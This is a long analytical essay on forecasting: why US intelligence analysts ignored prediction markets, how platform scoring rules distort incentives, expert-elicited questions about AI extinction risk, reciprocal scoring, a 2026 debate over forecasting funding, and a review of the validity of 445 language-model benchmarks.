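The neglected forecasts at least had a clear meaning. Traditional reports often covered subjects that mattered to policymakers but did not give a clear probability. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) traces the slow attempts to fix this. The agencies' 2007 standards for analysis did not discuss probabilities. A 2015 revision attached a probability range to each approved phrase, such as 55 to 80% for "likely".

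That range is still wide. If the event happens, the Brier score for 55% is about five times as bad as the score for 80%, so "likely" covers both a mediocre forecast and a good one. An official who would act only above 70% also can't tell from "likely" whether to act. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials and former analysts what "moderately likely" meant to them, most answers fell between 50 and 75%.

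Agencies can score ordinary analysis if analysts state probabilities as numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the analysts' probabilities implied. These forecasts did considerably better than either the market or the reports in the US comparison, though the American questions may have been harder. The Canadian work also suggests that agencies need not choose between clear questions and important ones, since the analysts were putting numbers on forecasts that their reports needed anyway.

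Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were more underconfident in forecasts of greater policy importance, giving probabilities that were too close to 50%. The analysts may have faced more pressure over these forecasts and hedged to protect themselves. Suppose an official will act only if an event is at least 80% likely, and an analyst gives a 70% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. The analyst has favoured the right outcome, but the official will wrongly do nothing. An average over all forecasts could hide this problem if most of them are less important.

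### What the officials said

Samotin and colleagues wanted to know why analysts had ignored the market and the ACE forecasts. Between June 2021 and May 2022, they held 25 structured 30-minute interviews with people who had produced or used intelligence analysis. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. All knew of the market or ACE.

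The researchers' main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent. They sorted the answers under five possible explanations they had prepared from earlier scholarship. Each researcher coded every interview separately, and they discussed any disagreements. They counted generously, so an answer could fall under several explanations, and the average interview fell under 1.8.

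| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What they typically said |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% (15 people) | Analysts gain nothing by using the tools, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% (14) | Decision-makers can't act on the probabilities, or no senior person wants them |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% (12) | People do not know how accurate the forecasts are |
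| Ease of use | 8% (2) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% (2) | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

The gap between the three common explanations and the two rare ones is statistically significant, but the differences among the three common ones are not, so their order means little.

Several interviewees thought that analysts had reason to fear the tools. The market gave a junior analyst's trades the same standing as a senior colleague's. One interviewee suspected that middle managers disliked the prospect of a record of "where they were inaccurate". The government case study of ACE gives some support to this. It reports that analysts could be reluctant to give forecasts that others would score, and that anonymity made it easier for forecasters to take the risk. Others saw no point in the market, and one former analyst had assumed its users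 were people "who did not have an actual job".

Interviewees also complained about relevance. One said that supporters of forecasting spent too much effort on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another found the market's forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant, and expected busy policymakers to set them aside to read later. A third said that readers struggled with probabilities given without the reasoning behind them.

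One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Whether a particular choice does depends on how much harm each option could cause. Suppose that evacuating an embassy causes 10 units of harm and staying through a coup causes 40. Evacuating is then better if the chance of a coup exceeds 25%, so an ambassador should stay at 20% and leave at 40%. If staying through a coup causes only 20 units of harm, the threshold is 50% and the ambassador should stay in both cases. The interviewee may be right about most choices, but finding out requires asking decision-makers what would change their plans.

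The sample limits how far these results generalise. The researchers found interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts and other interviewees' recommendations, so the group probably liked forecasting more than most officials do. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they collected opinions about causes without testing those causes. Another weakness is that the main question asked what would help future projects. Someone who answers "find a senior sponsor" has proposed a remedy, but the lack of a sponsor may not be why that person didn't use the market.

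### Wrong questions, or no reason to use the answers

The forecasts may have been little used because the questions had too little to do with anyone's decisions. Or the questions may have been good enough, but analysts and managers had no reason to use the answers. The interviews cannot distinguish these explanations very well, because none of the five prepared explanations was that the forecasters had asked the wrong questions. The complaint about things that can be measured was counted under "lack of interest", together with officials' dislike of probabilities and the absence of a senior sponsor, so the 56% is not the share who thought the questions were irrelevant.

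There is good evidence that the designers did not start from decisions. IARPA's sample questions were not tied to a user, and its targets concerned accuracy and comprehension. Ciocca and colleagues conclude that some government forecasting programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind. They also found that officials most immediately wanted explicit percentages instead of words like "likely". Their study shares an author and at least some interviews with the study by Samotin and colleagues. If some of the same people wanted percentages but ignored the market's, they may have wanted them on other questions.

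But irrelevance can't be the only reason analysts rarely used the forecasts. The 99 questions in the accuracy comparison came from the agencies' own reports, and the office that produced the reports reviewed the wording. The questions were narrower than the originals, but they would still have been relevant to an analyst updating one of those reports. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, gives similar evidence in Statecraft's interview *How to Predict the Future*. He recalls that the market's strongest supporters were analysts who had a hard question and wanted to see what colleagues thought and why. For example, they might watch whether the probability of conflict in Kashmir was rising, then look for the evidence behind the change.

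The way the market ended also suggests that the obstacle was institutional. IARPA had paid to develop it and thousands of people had used it, so the problem was neither the initial cost nor a lack of volunteers. The market closed after one body returned it and another decided that it fell outside that body's mandate. Most interviewees who mentioned a lack of interest thought a senior sponsor could overcome it without every policymaker having to learn to like probabilities.

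The better-supported explanation for the low use is that the forecasts had no owner and nobody was rewarded for using them. Poorly chosen questions probably reduced use further, since a forecast that would clearly have helped with an urgent decision might have attracted a sponsor. Even such a forecast might not have found one, because senior officials do not always reason from probabilities when the stakes are high. When Axelrod studied the Carter administration's debate over a military rescue of American hostages in Iran, he found that participants cited about eight earlier hostage crises, nearly always ones they had personally experienced, and that nobody combined the cases to estimate the chance of success.

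An agency could test the effects of incentives and question choice separately. Some offices would keep the existing questions but have to address the forecasts in their reports. Other offices would let their policymakers choose the questions, with no such requirement. If citations rose only in the first group, incentives would be the more likely reason that analysts rarely used the forecasts. Citations would still be an imperfect measure, because an analyst can cite a forecast to satisfy a rule without affecting the decision.

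### Sponsors, mandates and later programmes

Sixty percent of interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Supporters thought this would expose disputes and make it harder to select convenient evidence. Opponents expected analysts to comply superficially or resist. Samotin and colleagues favour giving crowd forecasting a senior sponsor and a permanent place in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One interviewee suggested including some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, so that other offices would want their work to appear there too.

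Officials could support forecasting research without supporting its use. Matheny says that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, and two of his deputies protected the research. But Tetlock recalled, according to the Long Now Foundation, that senior intelligence officials opposed ACE and younger staff pushed it through. The two accounts may describe different officials. Matheny believes the crowdsourcing effort needed its own budget and protection by top officials to survive, because managers had little motive to keep it going.

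Matheny would put the key questions of the National Security Council, which advises the president, on a forecasting platform. He has worked at the council, and says people there make very consequential decisions with little time to read and cannot wait months for a formal joint assessment. He would have liked quick forecasts of what would happen if the government took a particular action. Under his proposal, the forecasts would have a sponsor and the questions would be tied to choices, but officials would have to reveal which options they were considering.

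The British government launched its own forecasting tournament for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. Matheny says that IARPA's work prompted the tournament and that working-level analysts love it. Their enthusiasm is a good sign for participation, but it isn't evidence that ministers use the forecasts. Samotin and colleagues recommend studying the British programme to learn how design affects use.

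The US National Intelligence Council announced a new platform in 2021. Ciocca and colleagues listed it in June 2022 as INFER and said it was still under development. Matheny later told Statecraft that he knew of no US effort then running that resembled the earlier crowdsourcing one. In January 2026, the Atlas Institute was still urging intelligence agencies to use prediction markets, and it cited a proposal to include market forecasts in every future National Intelligence Council report. It is unclear from these accounts whether INFER or Cosmic Bazaar is still operating in 2026.

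## Forecasting AI risk: popular questions and informative ones

In the ACE tournament, a government sponsor set the questions and every team had to answer them. Many public forecasts about AI come instead from websites where people choose what to forecast. On Metaculus they compete for points and leaderboard rank, and on Manifold they trade with play money. Users write many of the questions on these sites. Professional writers add others, and outside organisations sometimes commission questions on topics that matter to them, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees*.

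The questions that attract the most forecasters tend to be interesting in themselves. In July 2024, the five most popular on Metaculus included who would win the US presidential election and whether an AI company would be a military power five years after the arrival of human-level AI. McCaslin and colleagues thought that only one of the five, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as a sign of something more important. Someone worried about what AI will do by 2100 also needs questions that resolve much sooner and whose answers would change their estimate of the danger, and popularity is not a reliable way to find them.

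### What forecasters gain by choosing their questions

As Metaculus notes in its *FAQ*, scores from many forecasts on different topics become an increasingly good measure of a forecaster. The comparison is only fair, though, if the forecasters faced similar questions. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact probability q of an event and reports it. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected score is

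q × (1 − q)² + (1 − q) × q² = q × (1 − q)

A forecaster who knows an event's true probability can expect a Brier score of 0.25 if that probability is 50%, and 0.0475 if it is 5%. Lower scores are better, but no amount of skill can improve on these. If a site ranks people by their average score, someone who answers only near-certain questions will beat an equally good forecaster who answers uncertain ones.

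Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster trying to keep a low average Brier score should skip questions whose expected score is worse than that average. If the average is 0.16, these are the questions with a probability between 20% and 80%, since the expected score at either limit is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen the average whatever happened, because even the more favourable outcome would score above 0.4², which is also 0.16. This is unfortunate, because people often learn most from the answer to a question on which they were very uncertain.

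Some platforms score each forecast against the crowd's, so answering a hard question hurts a forecaster's score less. But forecasters then have little reason to correct a confident crowd. If the crowd puts the chance of a disaster at 5% and one forecaster knows it is zero, correcting the crowd barely improves that forecaster's score. It can even worsen their average if they usually beat the crowd by more. But the difference between 5% and zero might matter a great deal to a government deciding what to spend on preventing the disaster.

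Metaculus, by contrast, rewarded total points, which encouraged people to answer every question. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's forecast on every question. At least one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had been less accurate per question than the community. Copying adds no information, and it slows the crowd's response to news because the average then includes many outdated forecasts.

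Forecasting competitors also put themselves at a disadvantage when they explain their reasoning, since rivals can use it. Nine of the top ten Metaculus forecasters left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize had to start requiring at least three comments from each participant.

The scoring on Good Judgment Open and related sites could reward forecasters for overstating a risk. Suppose a question is open for a year, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the event will happen in the first two weeks and no chance that it will happen later. If it happens, the question closes at once and the early forecasts decide the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. The forecaster therefore does best by starting at 74%, which gives an expected score of about 0.026 (lower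 is better), compared with 0.081 for an honest 10%. Many warnings concern events that would close a question early in this way, such as an AI malfunction killing at least 100 people before 2032.

Sempere and Lawsen's argument is mostly mathematical. They found one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where early forecasts looked too high in this way, but they did not think forecasters were doing it deliberately. Their analysis covers the scoring rules of 2021, and platforms can change their rules.

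### Questions written by AI

AI models can now write forecasting questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had them write 14,073 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. Other agents then rated each question, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating on three points: whether better research and judgement should produce a better forecast, whether the wording was unambiguous, and whether another AI agent would be able to find the answer. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions.

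These questions were good by the usual standards. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of them turned out to have no valid answer, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. More capable models also got better Brier scores on them, as they should on a test of forecasting ability.

Bosse and colleagues tried to optimise their questions for several qualities, including clear resolution, a reasonably early answer and a probability not too close to 0 or 100%. They class "decision-relevant" as a secondary quality, on the grounds that usefulness depends on who is deciding and in what context. This is sensible for a benchmark of AI forecasters, which isn't designed for a particular decision-maker, but it means that the questions vary in usefulness. An investor in Pakistani bonds could use a forecast of whether the International Monetary Fund will complete its next review of the country's loan programme.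 A forecast of whether the Toronto Maple Leafs will lead their division on New Year's Eve is unlikely to help an official make a decision. None of the set's 12 topic groups was devoted to AI, probably because the agents started mainly from general news.

The same method may also find informative questions when someone asks for them. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller ones whose answers should be relevant to the main one. When the model forecast these first, its average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of the gain may have come from extra research, or from fresher news, since the work on the smaller questions took place two days later. Bosse and colleagues leave questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will Y occur?" to future work, although they expect these to be especially valuable for decisions.

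### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, has looked for informative questions about AI risk. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) forecast threats to human survival. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Experts had commented on the draft questions, which McCaslin and colleagues think improved them, but this feedback did not identify the most informative ones.

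In the conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, FRI's researchers asked people directly which questions would be informative. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewer then usually asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, such as 2030, and would raise the estimate a lot. Interviewees picked the best event, revised their estimate as if it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The resulting chain of events and revised estimates is a conditional tree. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

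Most of the events were too vague to score, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with resolution criteria. They sometimes changed a threshold to keep an event from being almost certain or almost impossible. Some ideas were hard to make precise. For example, one interviewee suggested the development of AI that can plan and is aware of its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defined it. The writers turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed.

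Eight superforecasters judged the questions, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers used these judgements to help choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes rating each question in that set. In total, they gave these longer ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold.

### Value of information as a change in belief

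McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected change in a forecaster's belief, which depends on how much an answer would change that belief and how likely the answer is. A 2022 paper by Karger and colleagues gives an example from nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction but is extremely unlikely, while a naval skirmish that kills a few people is much more likely but would barely change the risk. The best questions are about events between these extremes.

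Let U be extinction and c the event in the question. The value is

P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where P(U|c) is the chance of extinction if the event happens. D measures the distance between a new probability a and an old probability b:

D(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This distance is zero if the probability stays the same. A forecaster who already thinks extinction almost impossible can't have much uncertainty to remove, so the researchers divide the value by the most that any question could achieve for that person, which is

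−P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove on average.

One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing many people from using their money, voting or moving freely. The forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, and thought the risk of extinction would rise to 10% if it happened and fall to about 0.05% if it did not. The distance between the original and revised forecasts is 0.367 for a yes and 0.00015 for a no, so the question's value is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is about 0.0079. The question is therefore expected to remove about 25% of this forecaster's uncertainty, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the unlikely case of a yes.

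### How the interview questions compared

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). These are some of the superforecasters' average ratings:

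| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with a response that experts think has not reduced the risk? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems prevent many people from using money, voting or moving freely by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
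| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Will AI match human intelligence before 2040? | Platforms | 0.14% |

The last question scored low because, on average, a yes left the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk almost unchanged, even though they were very unsure of the answer and gave it a 53% chance. The revenue question scored well even though it has a fairly clear numerical answer. Several of the other leading questions depend on the conclusions of an expert panel, so they take more work to settle and leave more room for dispute.

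The topics differed too. McCaslin and colleagues labelled the 75 interview questions and 265 AI questions from existing platforms, allowing more than one label per question. Harms from AI made up 20% of the interview labels and 7% of the platform labels. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, made up 20% and 12%. The platforms had a larger share of labels for AI capabilities and investment (48% against 36%) and for social, political and economic matters (33% against 24%). This suggests that the popular sites neglected some of what worried the experts, although most of these experts already thought the risk was high.

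### What the nine-fold advantage leaves open

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions designed to be informative with questions that were merely popular, and they acknowledge that one should expect the first kind to do better. Most of the 13 interview questions had also done well in an earlier round of quick ratings, in which the same eight superforecasters took part. The nine-fold figure therefore comes from comparing mostly preselected interview questions with popular platform questions, and a typical question from the 75 might have a smaller advantage.

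With so few raters, one person can strongly affect an average. The forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.55% average for that question, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the average for all the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third but remain well above that of the popular questions, so the finding does not depend on one forecaster. The ranking within the interview set is much less certain, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

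The result also depends on the raters' existing beliefs, and a question that is almost uninformative to a sceptic may be very informative to a worried expert. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, while a group of 11 experts who rated some of the same questions put it at about 17%. For the experts, the question about AI matching human intelligence before 2040 scored 4.19%, which made this popular platform question the third most informative of the 13 they considered. Only four to six experts rated each question, so this evidence is also weak.

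There is also little evidence that people can forecast accurately decades ahead or predict how a future event would change their minds. Many of the superforecasters' conditional estimates were at first logically inconsistent. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in 2024. FRI could ask the forecasters again in 2030 whether the answers had changed their estimates as they expected.

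The method took a lot of work. Experts were willing to be interviewed but less willing to rate questions, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that complicated questions may be less fun to forecast. They suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, and using AI to help write and filter them. The AI help may now be practical, given what Bosse and colleagues' agents can do, but someone would still have to check that the questions capture what the experts meant.

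Even if questions were cheaper, their answers could still change beliefs about extinction without changing any decision. Suppose an official will fund a safety programme only if she puts the risk above 5%. If she starts at 0.1% and would move to 10% after a yes, the answer could change what she does. Suppose a colleague with the same rule starts at 17%, and would move to 32% after a yes and 8% after a no. The answer would remove about 10% of his uncertainty on average, but he would fund the programme either way. A question that resolves in 2030 also cannot inform a decision due in 2027.

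McCaslin and colleagues expect their questions to be relevant to policy if the final outcome bears strongly on present decisions. Human extinction matters to policy in general, but finding questions for a particular policymaker also requires asking which actions they can take and what level of risk would justify each.

### Clusters of early indicators

A single early event is weak evidence about an outcome decades away, which is one reason to ask the clusters of small questions that Tetlock proposed. Karger and colleagues describe an example from 2015, when experts chose three early signs of a future in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. The experts looked for signs closely related to that future but not to each other.

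Suppose the upheaval has a 10% chance, and each of three signs is twice as likely to appear if the upheaval is coming as if it is not. If the signs are otherwise independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, from 1:9 to 8:9, and the chance rises to 47%. If the signs always appear together, the second and third add no information, so the odds only double, to 2:9, and the chance rises to 18%. Three AI benchmarks may be closer to the second case if scores on all of them improve whenever models get larger.

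Forecasters can score each sign within a year or two, so a cluster keeps much of the rigour of an ordinary tournament. The weak point is the choice of signs. Karger and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to check whether the experts have chosen well from the huge number of possibilities. A conditional tree makes the supposed links between the signs and the distant outcome explicit, but they remain opinions until that outcome happens or fails to happen.

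They proposed a test closer to real decisions. Researchers would randomly assign policymakers to see either forecasts from a well-constructed tree or a loose collection of questions from public sites, then compare how quickly each group changed its views. This would still measure changes of view rather than action, but it would involve the people who make policy, whereas the conditional-trees study relied on superforecasters and experts.

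### Scoring one team by another's forecasts

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, lets organisers score forecasters before the outcome is known. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team predicts that the other's median will be a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and it turns out to be 4%, the organisers can score the first team the next day. The same procedure works for judgements that no event will settle, such as which questions are most worth asking.

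Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could produce accurate forecasts rather than fashionable ones. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring methods. Those who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real events, and both groups did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check accuracy only on questions with known answers, and nobody has yet been able to check it for forecasts about 2050.

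In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues warn that teams might collude or settle on a low-effort guess. If everyone expects everyone else to write 50%, then writing 50% earns a perfect score. The organisers have to keep the teams apart and discourage these shortcuts. Even honest, hard-working teams may share a misconception, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A forecaster with unusual evidence may also have a reason to withhold it. If she believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 5%, she will score better by saying 5%.

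This is a real concern for AI because good forecasters have made some of the same errors. For example, the median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench in 2025 was 20 percentage points too low. Reciprocal scoring would have given a very high score to a team that predicted that median and a very low one to a team that predicted the actual result.

Karger and colleagues also want to use the method for policy. Teams would predict each other's estimates of how much a policy would reduce a risk if a government adopted it immediately. Assuming immediate adoption removes the question of whether and when politicians will act. An ordinary conditional forecast can mix a policy's effect with its timing, so a good policy looks useless because forecasters expect governments to adopt it only after the damage is done. These estimates are closer to what a policymaker needs than a probability of extinction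 is. They are also the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what immediate adoption would have done if it never happened.

### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026, people who make and sell forecasts argued in public about whether forecasting had improved any decisions. Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, called on donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to give where it does the most good, to stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had already spent nearly $100 million on it. He argued that their donations to other causes had got hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria, but that forecasters had no comparable list of better decisions. He thought that people had started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems to apply it to.

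Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and one of the researchers behind the conditional-trees study, replied that much of FRI's influence was confidential. He said FRI had informed decisions about AI companies' policies for handling more capable models and had advised senior US national security officials. He said decision-makers often found conditional policy forecasts the most helpful, such as estimates of how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. He also thought FRI should be judged alongside think tanks and research groups, whose influence is usually diffuse and hard to measure.

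Rosenberg's best public example concerns benchmarks. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon be saturated, and the tournament showed that progress on these benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Rosenberg said he had been told that these findings helped prompt a call for better benchmarks from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, and that the funder cited the tournament when it publicly explained the call.

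Adam Siegel had sold forecasting systems for 20 years, first through Inkling Markets and then through Cultivate Labs. He largely agreed with Abramovitch that there were few clear cases of forecasts improving decisions, but disagreed about the cause. His companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. By his account, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control, and Siegel concluded that organisations are not built to let forecasts change them. He thought funders had favoured work on accuracy and new platforms partly because it produces measurable results.

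The public evidence supports Abramovitch's complaint that the benefits are poorly documented. There may still have been benefits, since advice to a company or a security agency would often leave no public trace. Outside AI, supporters had earlier pointed to Metaculus forecasts that reportedly helped officials in El Paso and at Virginia's health department during the COVID-19 pandemic. But after spending on the scale Abramovitch describes, donors can reasonably expect more than a handful of examples, and it is fair to ask the organisations they funded to provide them.

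Rosenberg's benchmark example is better evidence than his confidential ones because outsiders can at least read the funder's account. It is still modest evidence, since the tournament was one influence among others and the same funder had paid for FRI's conditional-trees study, so it was already sympathetic. The funder seems to have been influenced partly by the finding that benchmark questions did not address the core of the disagreement. In this case, learning which questions were uninformative may have been as useful as any single probability.

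FRI has shared details of the confidential claims with its funders, who can judge them, but the public can't tell whether a company changed its policy or would have made the same choice anyway. One critic also argued that if superforecasters are wrong to think extinction unlikely, their advice may have made company policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts broadly agree. That weakens the objection, though both groups could still be wrong. He conceded that both had often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. FRI hopes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly, will help show whose forecasts deserve more trust.

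Siegel's explanation fits what US intelligence officials told interviewers about their own prediction market, which almost nobody had a reason to use. His evidence covers many organisations, but it is his own account of his customers, and a seller has an interest in blaming the buyer's culture rather than the product. It also does not rule out poor questions as a cause. Employees may stop taking part, and managers may stop reading, because the forecasts are about things they have no plans to act on. Siegel wants leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. If they did and then ignored the forecast, that would be much better evidence for his view than a cancelled contract.

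## Research benchmarks: what 445 tests measured

Many forecasting questions about AI concern the score a model will reach on a benchmark. The value of the answer depends on what the benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues examined what 445 language-model benchmarks measure and found weaknesses in nearly every one.

### How the reviewers chose and coded the tests

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out about three-quarters of those. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept the ones that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

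The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering the ability it claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. For a random sample of 46 papers, a second expert answered the same questions. The two sets of answers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what guessing would produce), so the percentages that follow are approximate.

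About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they claimed to measure. Among those that did, 48% gave a definition that other researchers might well dispute, as often happens with qualities such as "harmlessness". So about 59% of the benchmarks measured something undefined or contested. A contested definition isn't always a fault, because researchers can't settle what everyone means by harmlessness before they measure it, but readers need to know which meaning was used.

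Researchers often chose tasks because they were easy to obtain. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27% relied on them partly. About 43% took at least some of their questions from earlier benchmarks, and 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources. The paper's recommendations give lower totals for both practices. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

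Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model answers 84% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 80%. On a test this short, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7.5 points between two equally good models, so a reader who switches to the first model may gain nothing.

These shares count every paper equally, however widely its benchmark is used. The review leaves out tests that companies built and published themselves, as well as anything published after 2024.

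### From a claimed ability to a scored answer

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a fair example because it is one of the better benchmarks in this field. Its makers described it as a way to probe a model's "informal reasoning ability". A problem might ask what 12 pens cost if a shop sells 3 for $2. The model has to work out that 12 pens make four lots of three, multiply 4 by 2 and write 8. A computer compares that with the stored answer and awards a point.

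Earning the point doesn't by itself show that the model can reason, because it may have seen the problem during training, or one so similar that it only had to swap the numbers. Losing the point doesn't show that it can't reason either, since it may have planned the steps correctly but misread the question or made a multiplication error.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist for people who build benchmarks, and tried it on GSM8K:

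| Checklist item | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | It has a clear scope, but one score covers both reading and reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips also cost points; the makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative tasks | Writers started from varied prompts, and people checked the results; the set lacks reworded versions of the same problem |
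| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers wrote the problems from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination (test items leaking into training data) | It has no secret reserve of problems, and models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | The set is large, and the makers reported how much scores varied between runs |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not, though later researchers did |
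| Justify the test's validity | The makers compared it with other sets of maths problems, but said little about reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its scores are not a sound measure of logical reasoning in general. A company that sells homework help could use the score fairly directly, if it allowed for some leaked questions. A court would learn very little from it when deciding whether to let clerks use the same model to weigh conflicting testimony, because GSM8K problems don't require judging whether a witness is lying.

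Reusing an exam can cause a similar break unnoticed. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Language models have trouble with large numbers, and a benchmark built from AIME questions would not reveal this weakness.

### Why researchers build these tests

Researchers may have built their benchmarks as they did partly because expert judgement takes a lot of time, although Bean and colleagues did not ask them why. About 41% of the benchmarks used only exact match, which is automatic, while under 2% relied only on human ratings. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google tested an AI agent that interviews people about their symptoms. Clinicians spent more than 250 hours assessing 517 of the conversations, or about half an hour on each. For the larger group of participants who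 had reported a diagnosis, the researchers used an AI grader.

Benchmarks also leave out other people to make comparisons between models fairer. If a test includes a colleague who answers questions or a customer who changes her mind, two models may face different situations. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, accept this as a practical reason for the omission.

Researchers also want their benchmarks to be noticed. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports from AI developers, and many of the benchmarks appeared only a few times. A test is easier for developers to include if it runs automatically and rival companies have already published scores on it. Pressure to publish probably also encourages tests that are quick to make, because adapting an existing exam takes less time than recruiting patients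 or office workers, but there is little direct evidence of how much this matters.

Cost may become a bigger obstacle as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a question separates leading models best when its difficulty is close to what those models can manage. As models improve, easy questions stop being useful, and benchmark makers need harder ones that only a few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than derive, that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty.

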